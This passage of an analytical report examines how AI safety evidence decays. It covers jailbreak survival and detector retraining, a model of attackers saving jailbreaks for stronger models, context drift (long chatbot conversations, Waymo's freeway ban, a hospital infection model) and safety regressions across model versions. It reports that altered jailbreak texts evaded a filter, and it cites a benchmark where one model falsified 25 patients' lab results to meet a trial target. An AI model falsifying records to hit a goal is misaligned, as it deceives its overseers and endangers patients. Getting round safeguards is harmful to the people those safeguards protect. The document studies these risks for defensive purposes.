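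A second method, intended for unfamiliar jailbreaks, recognises a jailbreak by its effect. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the original request, attaches it to ten other harmful requests, and checks how many kinds of harm result. This caught 51% and 79% of the unfamiliar attacks, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months. On familiar jailbreaks it did worse than the retrained detector, catching 95.9% of the effective ones with a false alarm rate of 1%. It also acts only after the model has answered, so it is better suited to discovering new attacks than to blocking them.

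Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or design their jailbreaks to evade it. They also left out attacks spread over several messages. The rise to 5.5% therefore reflects only ordinary changes in jailbreaks over time. An attacker who can see that a filter has blocked a prompt can try a different one right away, without waiting nine months for jailbreaks to change.

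### The early ChatGPT tests

The first evidence on how long jailbreaks last comes from the same period. Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks from 11 major families circulating online on three date-stamped versions of GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Request with no jailbreak | Average of the 55 | Best of the 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
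| June 13, 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 6, 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The success rate without a jailbreak is high because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often answered. That rate barely changed, so the November version was no stricter in general. But 39 of the 55 jailbreaks now worked less than 10% of the time, and on average questions succeeded more often without a jailbreak than with one. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with an old jailbreak. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks.

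Some jailbreaks kept working. Among 129 from less popular families, the average success rate fell from 64.4% in March to 16.2% in November, but three still worked more than 80% of the time. This fits the idea that developers first block what they see most often. The safeguard was also easy to get around, because OpenAI had blocked particular texts without fixing the weakness they exploited. Lightly altered copies of the best jailbreak succeeded up to 85.7% of the time, and it usually took fewer than ten alterations to beat the original's success rate.

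The same paper reports that one highly effective jailbreak had been online for more than 240 days, but this doesn't show that it worked for that whole time. Its success rates were measured on the March version, which is frozen and so stays as vulnerable as it was.

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a range of attack methods on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On February 16, 2024, the name "GPT-3.5" began to refer to a newer version of the model, and almost every attack became less successful. The new version largely stopped the jailbreaks that people had written by hand and shared, while three methods that generate new text during an attack remained relatively effective. GPT-4 did not change versions in that period, and its results hardly changed.

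Chu and colleagues also tested jailbreak prompts on models other than the one they were generated for. One method succeeded 52% of the time on Llama 3 when it generated prompts for that model, but only 30% of the time with prompts generated for another model, Vicuna. Asking Llama 3 directly worked 39% of the time. Even if every known jailbreak prompt fails on a new version, that may therefore be little evidence about whether the methods that produced them still work.

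### A curve or a staircase

A half-life h normally goes with a smooth curve. If a jailbreak works today, the probability that it still works after Δ months is

S(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h)

A single half-life doesn't describe how long jailbreaks kept working on GPT-3.5, because it assumes that a working jailbreak is equally likely to fail in any month, however old it is. If we treat the average success rate of the 55 jailbreaks as a rough stand-in for the share still working, it halved about every 3 months between March and November. But at the March-to-June pace, halving would have taken more than nine years, and at the June-to-November pace, less than two months. Jailbreaks kept working while the model stayed the same, and most of them failed together when OpenAI changed it.

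Suppose a developer updates its safeguards every six months, and each update stops three quarters of the jailbreaks that still work. On average, the jailbreaks then have a half-life of three months. Jailbreaks found just after an update will all still work five months later, but the half-life formula predicts that only 31% will, so a developer who knows only the half-life will be too optimistic. Of the jailbreaks found a month before an update, only 25% will still work after that month, although the formula predicts 79%.

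The steps are probably smaller and more frequent on today's leading services, where a separate filter helps block jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues point out that a developer can retrain a filter much more often than the model itself. Across many models and developers, the steps may average out to roughly a curve. For one product, though, the update history is usually a better guide than a half-life.

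Chance in both the main training and the safety training affects which jailbreaks work on a model. To measure this effect, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models in nearly the same way. They ran the main training three times on each of 25 sets of training data, with different random settings, and then ran the same safety training twice, separately, on each resulting model. They called a jailbreak prompt reliable if it got past a model at least nine times in ten. A prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable on another 75% of the time when the two differed only in their safety training run, and 61% of the time when the main training was also rerun on the same data. Using different data as well lowered this only to 59%.

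Nobody had tried to block jailbreaks in Chang and colleagues' experiment, so a developer that rebuilds a model from scratch will lose some old jailbreaks by luck and may gain others. But most of the prompts that no longer counted as "reliable" still worked fairly often. The tenth of prompts that broke one model most often worked only about 7% less often on a model from a new training run on the same data. By contrast, the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested lost 85% of their success after one update, which looks like deliberate defence. Chang and colleagues used models with 1 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones, so their exact percentages may not carry over.

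### Old jailbreaks on recent models

Nobody appears to have published a measured half-life for jailbreaks on models released in 2025 or 2026. Failure-First, a project that tests models with jailbreaks, estimates that a typical technique's success rate against new model generations halves every 6 to 18 months. The project says this varies enormously between techniques. Because the range is wide and no dataset supports it, the estimate is closer to an informed guess.

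0DIN, the bug bounty programme, keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks that outside researchers have reported, and counts how many of them work on newer models. Figueroa (2025), in *0DIN's Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark*, reported that the programme was rerunning more than 450 of them every week, and that 82 worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 21 on its successor, Sonnet 4. In June 2026, 0DIN reported that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8, and at least 11 on Fable 5, where the suspension cut the testing short.

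These counts give an upper limit on the share of jailbreaks that keep working on the next model. Since 130 jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8, at most 70% of the 130 still worked on Opus 4.8. From Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, the limit is 26%. The true shares could be much lower, because some jailbreaks that worked on the newer model may have failed on the older one or entered the catalogue later. To allow a half-life to be calculated, 0DIN would have to publish which jailbreaks worked on which date. It may well have this data, since it repeats the tests every week.

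In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran 11 published attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates tended to fall in newer models. Several methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported, because the original evaluations had counted willing but off-topic answers as successes, while Huang and colleagues counted only complete answers to the harmful question. Comparing an old published success rate with the result of a newer, stricter test will therefore show a decline even if the attack works as well as before. Measuring an attack's half-life requires grading the answers the same way at both dates.

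A new model doesn't always resist attacks better than the last. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three models on the same two families of attack. Attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on Fable 5, but 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest. Fixed attacks, which don't adjust to the model's replies, almost never succeeded on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, but some adaptive attacks did. As with GPT-3.5, new models seem to block old attack texts more reliably than they block attackers who can adjust.

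### Jailbreaks held in reserve

All of this evidence concerns jailbreaks that somebody has revealed. An attacker who finds a strong one can keep it secret and wait for a more capable AI model. The 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out a simple model of this choice. In this model, using a jailbreak helps the developer discover and block it, so the attacker picks the best moment to use it.

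Waiting Δ months carries a risk, because the jailbreak survives with probability 2^(−Δ/h). It also brings a gain, because models improve. The essay assumes that a jailbreak worth $100 today will be worth $200 after capabilities have doubled once, $300 after they have doubled twice, and so on. If a doubling takes τ months, the value is multiplied by 1 + Δ/τ, and the expected value of waiting is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/τ)

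One more month of waiting adds 1/τ to the value but puts a fraction (ln 2)/h of the whole at risk. The attacker should stop waiting when the gain equals the loss, that is, when 1/τ = (ln 2/h)(1 + Δ/τ). The best delay is therefore

Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ)

The essay uses 4.3 months for τ. According to the research organisation METR, the length of task that AI models can complete doubles roughly that often. Waiting is then worthwhile only if h is greater than τ ln 2, or about 3 months.

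| Half-life | Best delay | Chance that it still works then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | – | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

With a half-life of 12 months, the attacker waits about 13 months, even though the jailbreak will more likely than not have stopped working by then. With a half-life of 6 months, the gain from waiting is only about 20%, so an attacker in any hurry would not wait. Impatience also shortens longer delays. If the attacker values money a year from now half as much as money today, a half-life of 12 months has the same effect as one of 6, and the best delay falls from 13 months to 4.

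The result also depends on how fast the value of misuse grows. If it doubled with every doubling of capability, the attacker should wait forever when h is longer than τ and otherwise use the jailbreak at once. If value levelled off, as it might for simple fraud, the attacker would gain less by waiting. The essay acknowledges both possibilities. Its argument also depends on jailbroken models staying capable, for which there is some evidence. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, but Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost only 7.7%. A saved jailbreak therefore gains value both because the later model can do more and because it loses less of its ability when jailbroken.

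The smooth survival curve is a weaker assumption, because old jailbreaks tend to fail when a new model is released, which is the event the attacker is waiting for. If the next model would double a jailbreak's value, waiting is worthwhile only when the jailbreak has a better than even chance of surviving the release. The jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue might have met that condition between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, where up to 70% survived, but not between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. However, researchers had already reported those jailbreaks. Secret ones should last longer because nobody is working to block them, so a half-life measured on public jailbreaks would probably be too short for this model of waiting.

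The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks but gives no confirmed case. Even the possibility weakens any conclusion that a safeguard is strong because nobody has been seen to break it lately. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody holds a strong jailbreak. If a holder would have an 80% chance of using it visibly within six months, six months without visible use reduce the probability that one exists to 17%. If a holder who is saving it for later would have only a 20% chance, the same six months reduce the probability only to 44%.

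A lack of observed attacks is least reassuring when models are improving quickly and jailbreaks last a long time. It is more informative about ordinary users, who have no reason to save a jailbreak for later, than about the skilled groups that worry developers most. Developers can make saving jailbreaks less attractive by paying for reports, but if jailbreaks have a half-life of 12 months, the reward would have to be almost twice what the attacker could gain from using the jailbreak now.

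### The comparison with software flaws

Governments and criminals have long stockpiled software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. The essay cites Ablon and Bogart's estimate that the median flaw of this kind survives about five years before someone discovers and discloses it. With a half-life of 60 months, the formula gives a delay of almost seven years. Capabilities would have doubled 19 times by then, and it would be unwise to trust the model's assumptions that far ahead.

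Jailbreaks of hosted models probably don't last nearly as long as software flaws. A developer can replace a filter for every user on the same day, and each new model may break an old jailbreak by accident. To check whether a jailbreak still works, an attacker has to send it to the developer's servers, where it may be noticed, whereas they can check a software flaw on a private copy of the software. But fixing a software flaw usually removes it, while GPT-3.5's safeguard stopped familiar jailbreak texts and let altered copies through.

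The two also differ in what happens after a fix. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long public fixes to the Linux kernel took to reach Android, which is built on that kernel. On the kernel branches that Google updates monthly, the median delay was 21.5 days, and 8.5% of cases were still unfixed after 90 days. For releases on Google's Pixel phones, the median was 181 days, though this was based on only eight cases. During these delays, anyone could read the fix and work out the flaw.

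A company that serves a model from its own computers can avoid this delay, but only for users who are on the current version. Some customers stay on an older version so that its behaviour won't change, and people who have downloaded a model's weights may never update them. Old jailbreaks keep working for these users. The success rate of Shen and colleagues' best prompt fell to 47.7% on the November version of GPT-3.5, but it was still 99.8% on the March version.

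## Changes in users, uses and conditions

A safety finding can also go out of date when nobody attacks the system and its developer does not change it. Context drift is a change, since the test, in who uses the system, what they use it for, or the conditions they use it under. The school caused context drift when it bought the customer-service assistant for its pupils.

In the formula P(failure | M, S, T, D, A) < b, context drift can change the mix of inputs D, what counts as a failure, or how low the bound b should be.

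### Inputs, right answers and reliance

A shift in inputs means the system receives requests that were rare or absent in the test. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a speech recogniser trained on adult voices. The safety argument depends on its speakers being adults. If children start talking to it, the argument no longer covers its use, even though the correct transcription of a sentence is the same as before.

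The right response to a request can change even when the request stays the same. Suppose a regulator lowers the maximum recommended dose of a painkiller in April. A chatbot that still quotes the old maximum is now giving dangerous advice, although its answer was correct in March. A developer can also change what counts as the right response by changing its own standards. OpenAI once specified a single ideal behaviour for all ChatGPT users and later added protections for those it knows are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). A reply to a 15-year-old that passed a test based on the old standard could therefore fail one based on the new standard.

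Reliance shifts when different people act on a system's output, or when people act on it differently. OpenAI observed that people had come to use ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and emotional support as well as for search, coding and writing. It gives the example of a user who enthusiastically says that, after two nights without sleep, they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A playful reply does no harm if the user is joking, but it could be disastrous if they are about to drive. Even if the model makes this mistake no more often than before, each mistake can now do much more harm.

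These shifts often happen together, but they call for different responses. If the mix of inputs changes, the old results for each type of request may still be valid, and the developer only has to weight them differently. If the right answer changes, rerunning the old test doesn't help, because it still marks the outdated answer as correct. If people start relying on the system in a different way, the measured failure rate may still be accurate, but a rate that was acceptable for a writing aid may be far too high for a counsellor.

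### How the mix changes the total

Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of routine requests and 1% of sensitive ones, and neither rate ever changes. If s is the share of requests that are sensitive, the overall failure rate is

(1 − s) × 0.01% + s × 1%

With 1% sensitive requests, this comes to 0.0099% + 0.01%, or about 0.02%. With 10%, it is 0.009% + 0.1%, or about 0.11%.

| Sensitive share of requests | Overall failure rate | Failures per million requests | Share of failures from sensitive requests |
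|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020% | 199 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.060% | 595 | 84% |
| 10% | 0.109% | 1,090 | 92% |
| 20% | 0.208% | 2,080 | 96% |

The failure rate rises more than fivefold between the first row and the third, though the model itself has not changed. A developer that had promised a rate below 0.1% would break that promise once sensitive requests passed about 9% of the total. About nine in ten requests would still be routine at that point, so the people running the product might not notice much difference.

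A random sample of the old traffic also gives little warning. A test of 3,000 requests from the original mix would contain about 30 sensitive ones, and the model would have a 55% chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure. By the rule for clean tests, that result puts the overall failure rate below 0.1% for the old mix. But 30 sensitive requests without a failure show only that the failure rate on such requests is below about 9.5%. If sensitive requests grew to a tenth of the traffic, the overall failure rate could be as high as about 1% and still be consistent with the same test.

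The obvious remedy is to test a much larger share of sensitive requests than appears in real traffic, and to report their rate separately from the rate for other requests. Anyone who knows the current mix can then calculate the current overall rate without running a new test. This works only if the rate within each category stays the same, which it may not. If the sensitive requests were questions about medicines in spring and messages from people in acute distress by autumn, the old 1% would be weak evidence about the new requests. Such changes may partly explain the swings in misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues saw within a single model's deployment.

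A machine will make mistakes more often if it encounters a hazard more often than its designers expected, even if its accuracy doesn't change. Picardi and colleagues describe an object classifier that is right 87% of the time and assume that it encounters the relevant object once every 10 hours, so it makes a mistake about every 77 hours. If someone moves the machine to a place where it encounters the object every hour, it will make a mistake about every 8 hours.

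### Long conversations

Conditions can also change within a single conversation. A chatbot's software normally sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one, so the model's input is much longer for the hundredth reply than for the first. If testers mostly used short exchanges, a long conversation gives the model inputs unlike most of those they tested, even if the user stays the same.

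In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could become less effective as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or how many messages it took. A developer could have tested the first reply thousands of times, found no problem, and learned almost nothing about this failure.

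OpenAI later updated GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of suicide-related responses that met the company's standard rose from 77% to 91%, and the company put the updated model's reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95%. If the 95% figure refers to whole conversations, up to one in 20 could still go wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further updates for cases in which the signs of risk are subtle or emerge over time.

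The controlled study *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift over many turns levelled off instead of growing without limit. This held both in artificial rewriting tasks and in τ-bench, a benchmark built on simulated customer-service conversations. The study measured how far models strayed using KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions, and scores from an AI judge. Reminders shifted the level at which the drift settled.

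A very simple equation shows how this can happen. It is an illustration and not the study's own model. Let D(t) now stand for the amount of drift after t turns. Each turn adds a fixed amount a, while the model corrects a fraction r of the drift it already has:

D(t + 1) = (1 − r) × D(t) + a

The drift levels off at a/r, where the amount added each turn equals the amount corrected. If r is 10%, the drift gets halfway to that level in about seven turns. A test would measure only 27% of the final drift if it stopped after three turns, but 96% if it ran for 30. If real conversations behave like this, testers need to continue past the early rise, but they don't need to simulate thousands of messages.

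The study doesn't contradict what OpenAI reported, because it measured average drift in tasks such as rewriting. A safeguard for people in crisis might fail before the average settles, or fail rarely and badly after it has. Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If each reply has a constant 0.1% chance of breaching a safeguard, the chance of at least one breach is 1% over 10 replies and 18% over 200, even without drift. A developer that sees more failures in long conversations therefore needs to check whether the failure rate per reply has gone up, because a weakening safeguard needs a different repair from one that only has more chances to fail.

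### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a far better crash record than human drivers when California banned its cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. The company had expanded onto freeways only the year before, and road construction soon became a problem.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists six occasions in April 2026 when its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo blamed software that put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving. On June 16 it began updating the software on 3,871 vehicles, and on June 25 it began restoring freeway service.

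By October the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down.

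California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on November 11 by barring Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department calling the freeway service an "imminent hazard" to the public because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter counts freeway service in five of the 15 areas where the company operates. The cars kept running on city streets.

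Two recalls followed, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported on November 21 in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned people directing traffic by hand. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed the hand-signal problem before it filed the recall, but at the end of November it had no lasting remedy for closed lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways.

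This case involves more than context drift. Freeways were a new setting, and road crews keep changing which lanes are closed, but Waymo had also changed its software in June. The June fix may never have covered the kinds of closure that the cars met in the autumn, in which case the belief that it worked was wrong from the start rather than out of date. Without a count of the closures that the cars handled correctly, outsiders can't tell whether the cars had become worse at recognising closures or were just meeting more of them.

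### A good average and a bad condition

Seven weeks before the ban, Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company estimated that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or 841 fewer, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo has an obvious interest in favorable results, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes the study, which covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

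The 82% figure and the freeway ban are compatible, because the figure could hardly have reflected the problem. The method Waymo published with its data through December 2025 compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because Waymo had too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The method also counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that drives through a construction zone without crashing. The September figures end in June, more than three months before the autumn incidents began.

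Even an average that included freeways might have looked fine. If a fleet had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on 98% of its miles and no advantage on the other 2%, its overall reduction would still be about 82% (0.98 × 84%), assuming the human crash rate is the same on both. The fleet's safety on that 2% could get considerably worse before anyone noticed a change in the total.

Waymo stressed that none of the eleven autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, but eleven is a small sample. If each incident independently had the same chance of ending in a collision, the 95% upper bound on that chance would be 24%. The real evidence is even weaker, because several cars sometimes drove into the same closure, so the incidents were not all independent. A road worker behind the cones needs to know the chance that a car will come through them, and safe miles in the city don't measure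 that, however many there are. California left the cars on its city streets, so I would not read the ban as a judgment on the cars' average safety.

### An infection model at a hospital

Hospitals can measure this kind of decline more precisely because they eventually learn which patients fell ill. One of the clearest studies, though its technology is now dated, is *Mind the Performance Gap* (Otles, Oh and colleagues, 2021), which examined a model that estimates each patient's risk of catching an infection in hospital. The researchers first tested the model on past records from 2019–2020, then ran it live on 26,864 hospital stays between July 2020 and June 2021 and compared the results.

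The model's ability to rank patients hardly changed. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one, fell from 0.778 to 0.767, well within the margin of error. But its predicted probabilities became less accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, rose from 0.163 to 0.189 (lower is better). A ward that checks the 20 patients with the highest scores might never notice this, but a ward that acts whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed threshold could treat too many or too few patients.

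Otles and colleagues found that the live data feed accounted for most of the gap between the first test and the live year, because it delivered records differently from the research database used in the first test. The live year fell in the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic, which could also have changed patients and care, so they measured the effect of the new year separately. Retraining the model on newer research records, on the assumption that the hospital's patients had changed, would not have fixed the main problem.

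The pandemic did disrupt other models. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm because changes in its patients were causing false alerts (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*).

### From narrow systems to general-purpose models

Taxis and hospital models are easier to check than chatbots. A taxi company knows how far its cars have driven and whether they crashed, and a hospital knows whether a patient caught an infection. A chatbot company can count conversations, but it rarely learns whether someone followed bad advice, or whether the person asking was a novelist or somebody in danger. Open-ended conversation presents both of the obstacles that Picardi and colleagues identify in monitoring a learned system in use: shifts are hard to detect in complex inputs such as images,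 and often nobody knows the correct output.

The reasoning about averages still applies to chatbots, because it requires only that failure rates differ between conditions, but the size of the effect in other systems can't be assumed to match. For example, a 16% rise in one hospital model's Brier score doesn't show how quickly the evidence for a chatbot's safeguards goes out of date. A general-purpose model has seen a much wider range of text in training and may cope better with an unfamiliar request than a model built to predict one infection. But its users can also change what they use it for overnight without asking anyone, whereas Waymo itself decided to send its cars onto the freeway and could take them off again.

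## Changes to the model

A chatbot's developer can change it overnight, just as its users can change what they do with it. Developers intend most updates as improvements, and many are, but an update can also cause a safety regression, where the new version behaves less safely than the one it replaces.

### What counts as a change

New weights are the most obvious change, but the same weights can also behave differently when the developer changes something around them.

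| Change | What happens | How it can affect safety |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developer trains the model further or replaces it | Training for one quality, such as friendliness, can weaken another |
| Revised system prompt | The developer edits the standing instructions that the model gets before each conversation | One added line can change how the model treats every user |
| Altered filter | Engineers make the filter stricter or looser | A looser filter lets through answers that the old one blocked |
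| Different reasoning mode | The model starts or stops writing out its reasoning before it answers | The model may answer requests that it would refuse in the other mode |
| Redirected model name | A name such as "latest" begins to point to another model | Findings about the old model stop applying all at once |

Some laws define when a change is "substantial", but even a change that falls below the legal line can undermine a safety finding.

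Ordinary quality scores can stay level through any of these changes. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and an update raises the share of harmful requests that the model answers from 1% to 10%. Harmful answers increase tenfold, but only from 0.001% to 0.01% of all replies, which is too little to affect an overall score. The score may even rise if it rewards helpfulness.

An average can also hide losses behind gains. If an update fixes 5% of the tasks in a test and breaks another 3%, the score rises by two points. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in the security of computer code. They checked whether 380,800 programs, written by 32 models from seven families, worked and withstood an attack. In every family, the newest models wrote more working, secure code than the first ones. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro often made a kind of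 arithmetic error that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were also worse than earlier models at stopping an attacker from using up a computer's resources. Earlier models had used a plain text search, while the newest ones used a more flexible search that is easier to abuse.

Companies that build on a model may not hear about a change to it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) notes that a provider can update the weights, safety policies or servers while customers' software keeps contacting the same address. The provider may consider the change too small to announce, or may not want to tell attackers about a new filter. It may also not know that the model's behaviour has changed. Chishti and colleagues cite three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16%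 of requests. Even a full announcement may not help much, because the provider doesn't know which behaviours each customer depends on.

### Are newer versions safer?

Google's open Gemma models provide a simple test, because anyone can still download the old generations and attack them under the same conditions. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) ran an automated search for new attacks three times against each of four generations. An attack counted as successful if an AI judge decided that the model had not refused and its answer was harmful.

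| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, in billions of parameters | 7 | 9 | 12 | 31 |
| Success of harmful requests with no attack search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Success of newly generated attacks | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Range over the three runs | not given | 9.7–30.6% | 32.9–35.2% | 7.5–14.8% |

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, but each model had only three runs. If two models were equally safe, all three runs of one would still do worse than all three runs of the other 10% of the time by chance, because this happens in 2 of the 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. Mitra therefore doesn't call the difference statistically significant, although the simpler test without an attack search gave nearly the same ranking.

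The cause is also uncertain. Gemma 3 was the first generation to handle images, and Mitra suggests the redesign may have disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 handles images too and was the safest of the four, so image handling doesn't make a regression inevitable. The improvement from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was uneven. The success rate of attacks asking for help with cybercrime fell from 83% to 2%, but the rate for misinformation fell only from 80% to 53%. A company that worries mainly about misinformation would find Gemma 4 much worse than Gemma 2, where the rate was 17%.

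Commercial models have also become less safe in some comparisons. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 harmful prompts, half of them with images, to two generations of four model families. People then gave 82,256 ratings of how harmful the answers were. The paper reports that attack success rose by 8% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and by 10% from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5, but fell by 7% for Mistral's Pixtral and 5% for Alibaba's Qwen.

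The direction of the GPT and Claude results is more reliable than their size. The paper also gives separate rates for prompts with and without images, which rise from 4–7% for GPT-4o to 26–27% for GPT-5 but hardly change for Qwen. One likely reason for the increases is that the newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often. A refusal counts as harmless, so making a model less evasive also gives it more chances to say something harmful.

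A model can also behave badly when nobody is attacking it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 40 workplace tasks in which breaking a rule would help them reach a target. In one task, the model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a medical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Each task had one version that ordered the model to reach the target and another that only described the target as desirable.

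Li and colleagues compared nine models from 2025 with their successors. The share of runs with a deliberate violation fell in five families and rose in four. It rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Only these two changes in the rate were too large to attribute to chance. In the Gemini, GLM and MiniMax families, the average severity of the behaviour clearly fell, though the drop in the rate could have been due to chance. The tasks were artificial and AI models judged the results, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models break rules at real companies. But they show that a company that moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 could not assume its old findings about the model's behaviour under pressure still applied.

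### Old attacks and new attacks

When Huang and colleagues reran published jailbreak methods, newer models were generally harder to attack. But developers can study a published method and train their next model to resist it, so old methods can become less successful even as new weaknesses appear.

Mitra's results show that replaying old attacks and searching for new ones can give opposite trends for the same pair of models. Attacks that the search generated against Gemma 2 succeeded on that model 19.0% of the time, but less than 7% succeeded when Mitra replayed them on Gemma 3. A new search against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time.

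An attack tuned to one model often works badly on another, whichever came first. Attacks generated against the three later generations of Gemma succeeded on Gemma 1 only 4.7% to 7.9% of the time, and Google can't have trained Gemma 1 to resist attacks that did not yet exist. The low replay rate therefore doesn't show that Google had blocked the old attacks. A developer that replays the attacks that broke its old model on a new one will usually see them succeed less often, even if the new model is more vulnerable overall.

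A fixed set can also show a regression, as Ford and colleagues found when the newer GPT and Claude models refused less. Replaying old attacks is a good way to check whether a fixed vulnerability has returned. Testers have to search each version again, with the same effort and tools, to learn how hard new vulnerabilities are to find.

Keeping the tools the same is difficult, because the AI models that generate attacks improve too. In the comparison described earlier, where Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, a newer model generated the attacks on Fable 5.1. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, acknowledges that this may explain part of the rise in attack success. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because one family of attacks succeeded only about half as often on Fable 5.1 in the child safety category, and a stronger attacker should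 not lower the success rate. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

Fable 5 also returned no text in 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, one family of attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, so much of the difference in that family's overall success rate came from how often the models replied. The other family succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable to those attacks even when only replies are counted.

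### How the judge changes the result

Testers usually have too many answers to read, so they use an AI model to decide which ones count as successful attacks. The choice of grading method can affect the results more than the difference between two versions of the model being tested. Huang and colleagues had people label 330 answers, 73 of which fully answered the harmful question. One published grading method counted about 305 of the same answers as successes, and another counted none.

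Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a success. The first version of Mitra's paper counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, which gave rates of 45.5%, 68.7% and 33.9% for the second, third and fourth Gemma generations. Requiring harmful content cut these rates by half or more but left their order unchanged. Even then, a larger judge confirmed only 34 of 46 answers that the original judge had labelled harmful.

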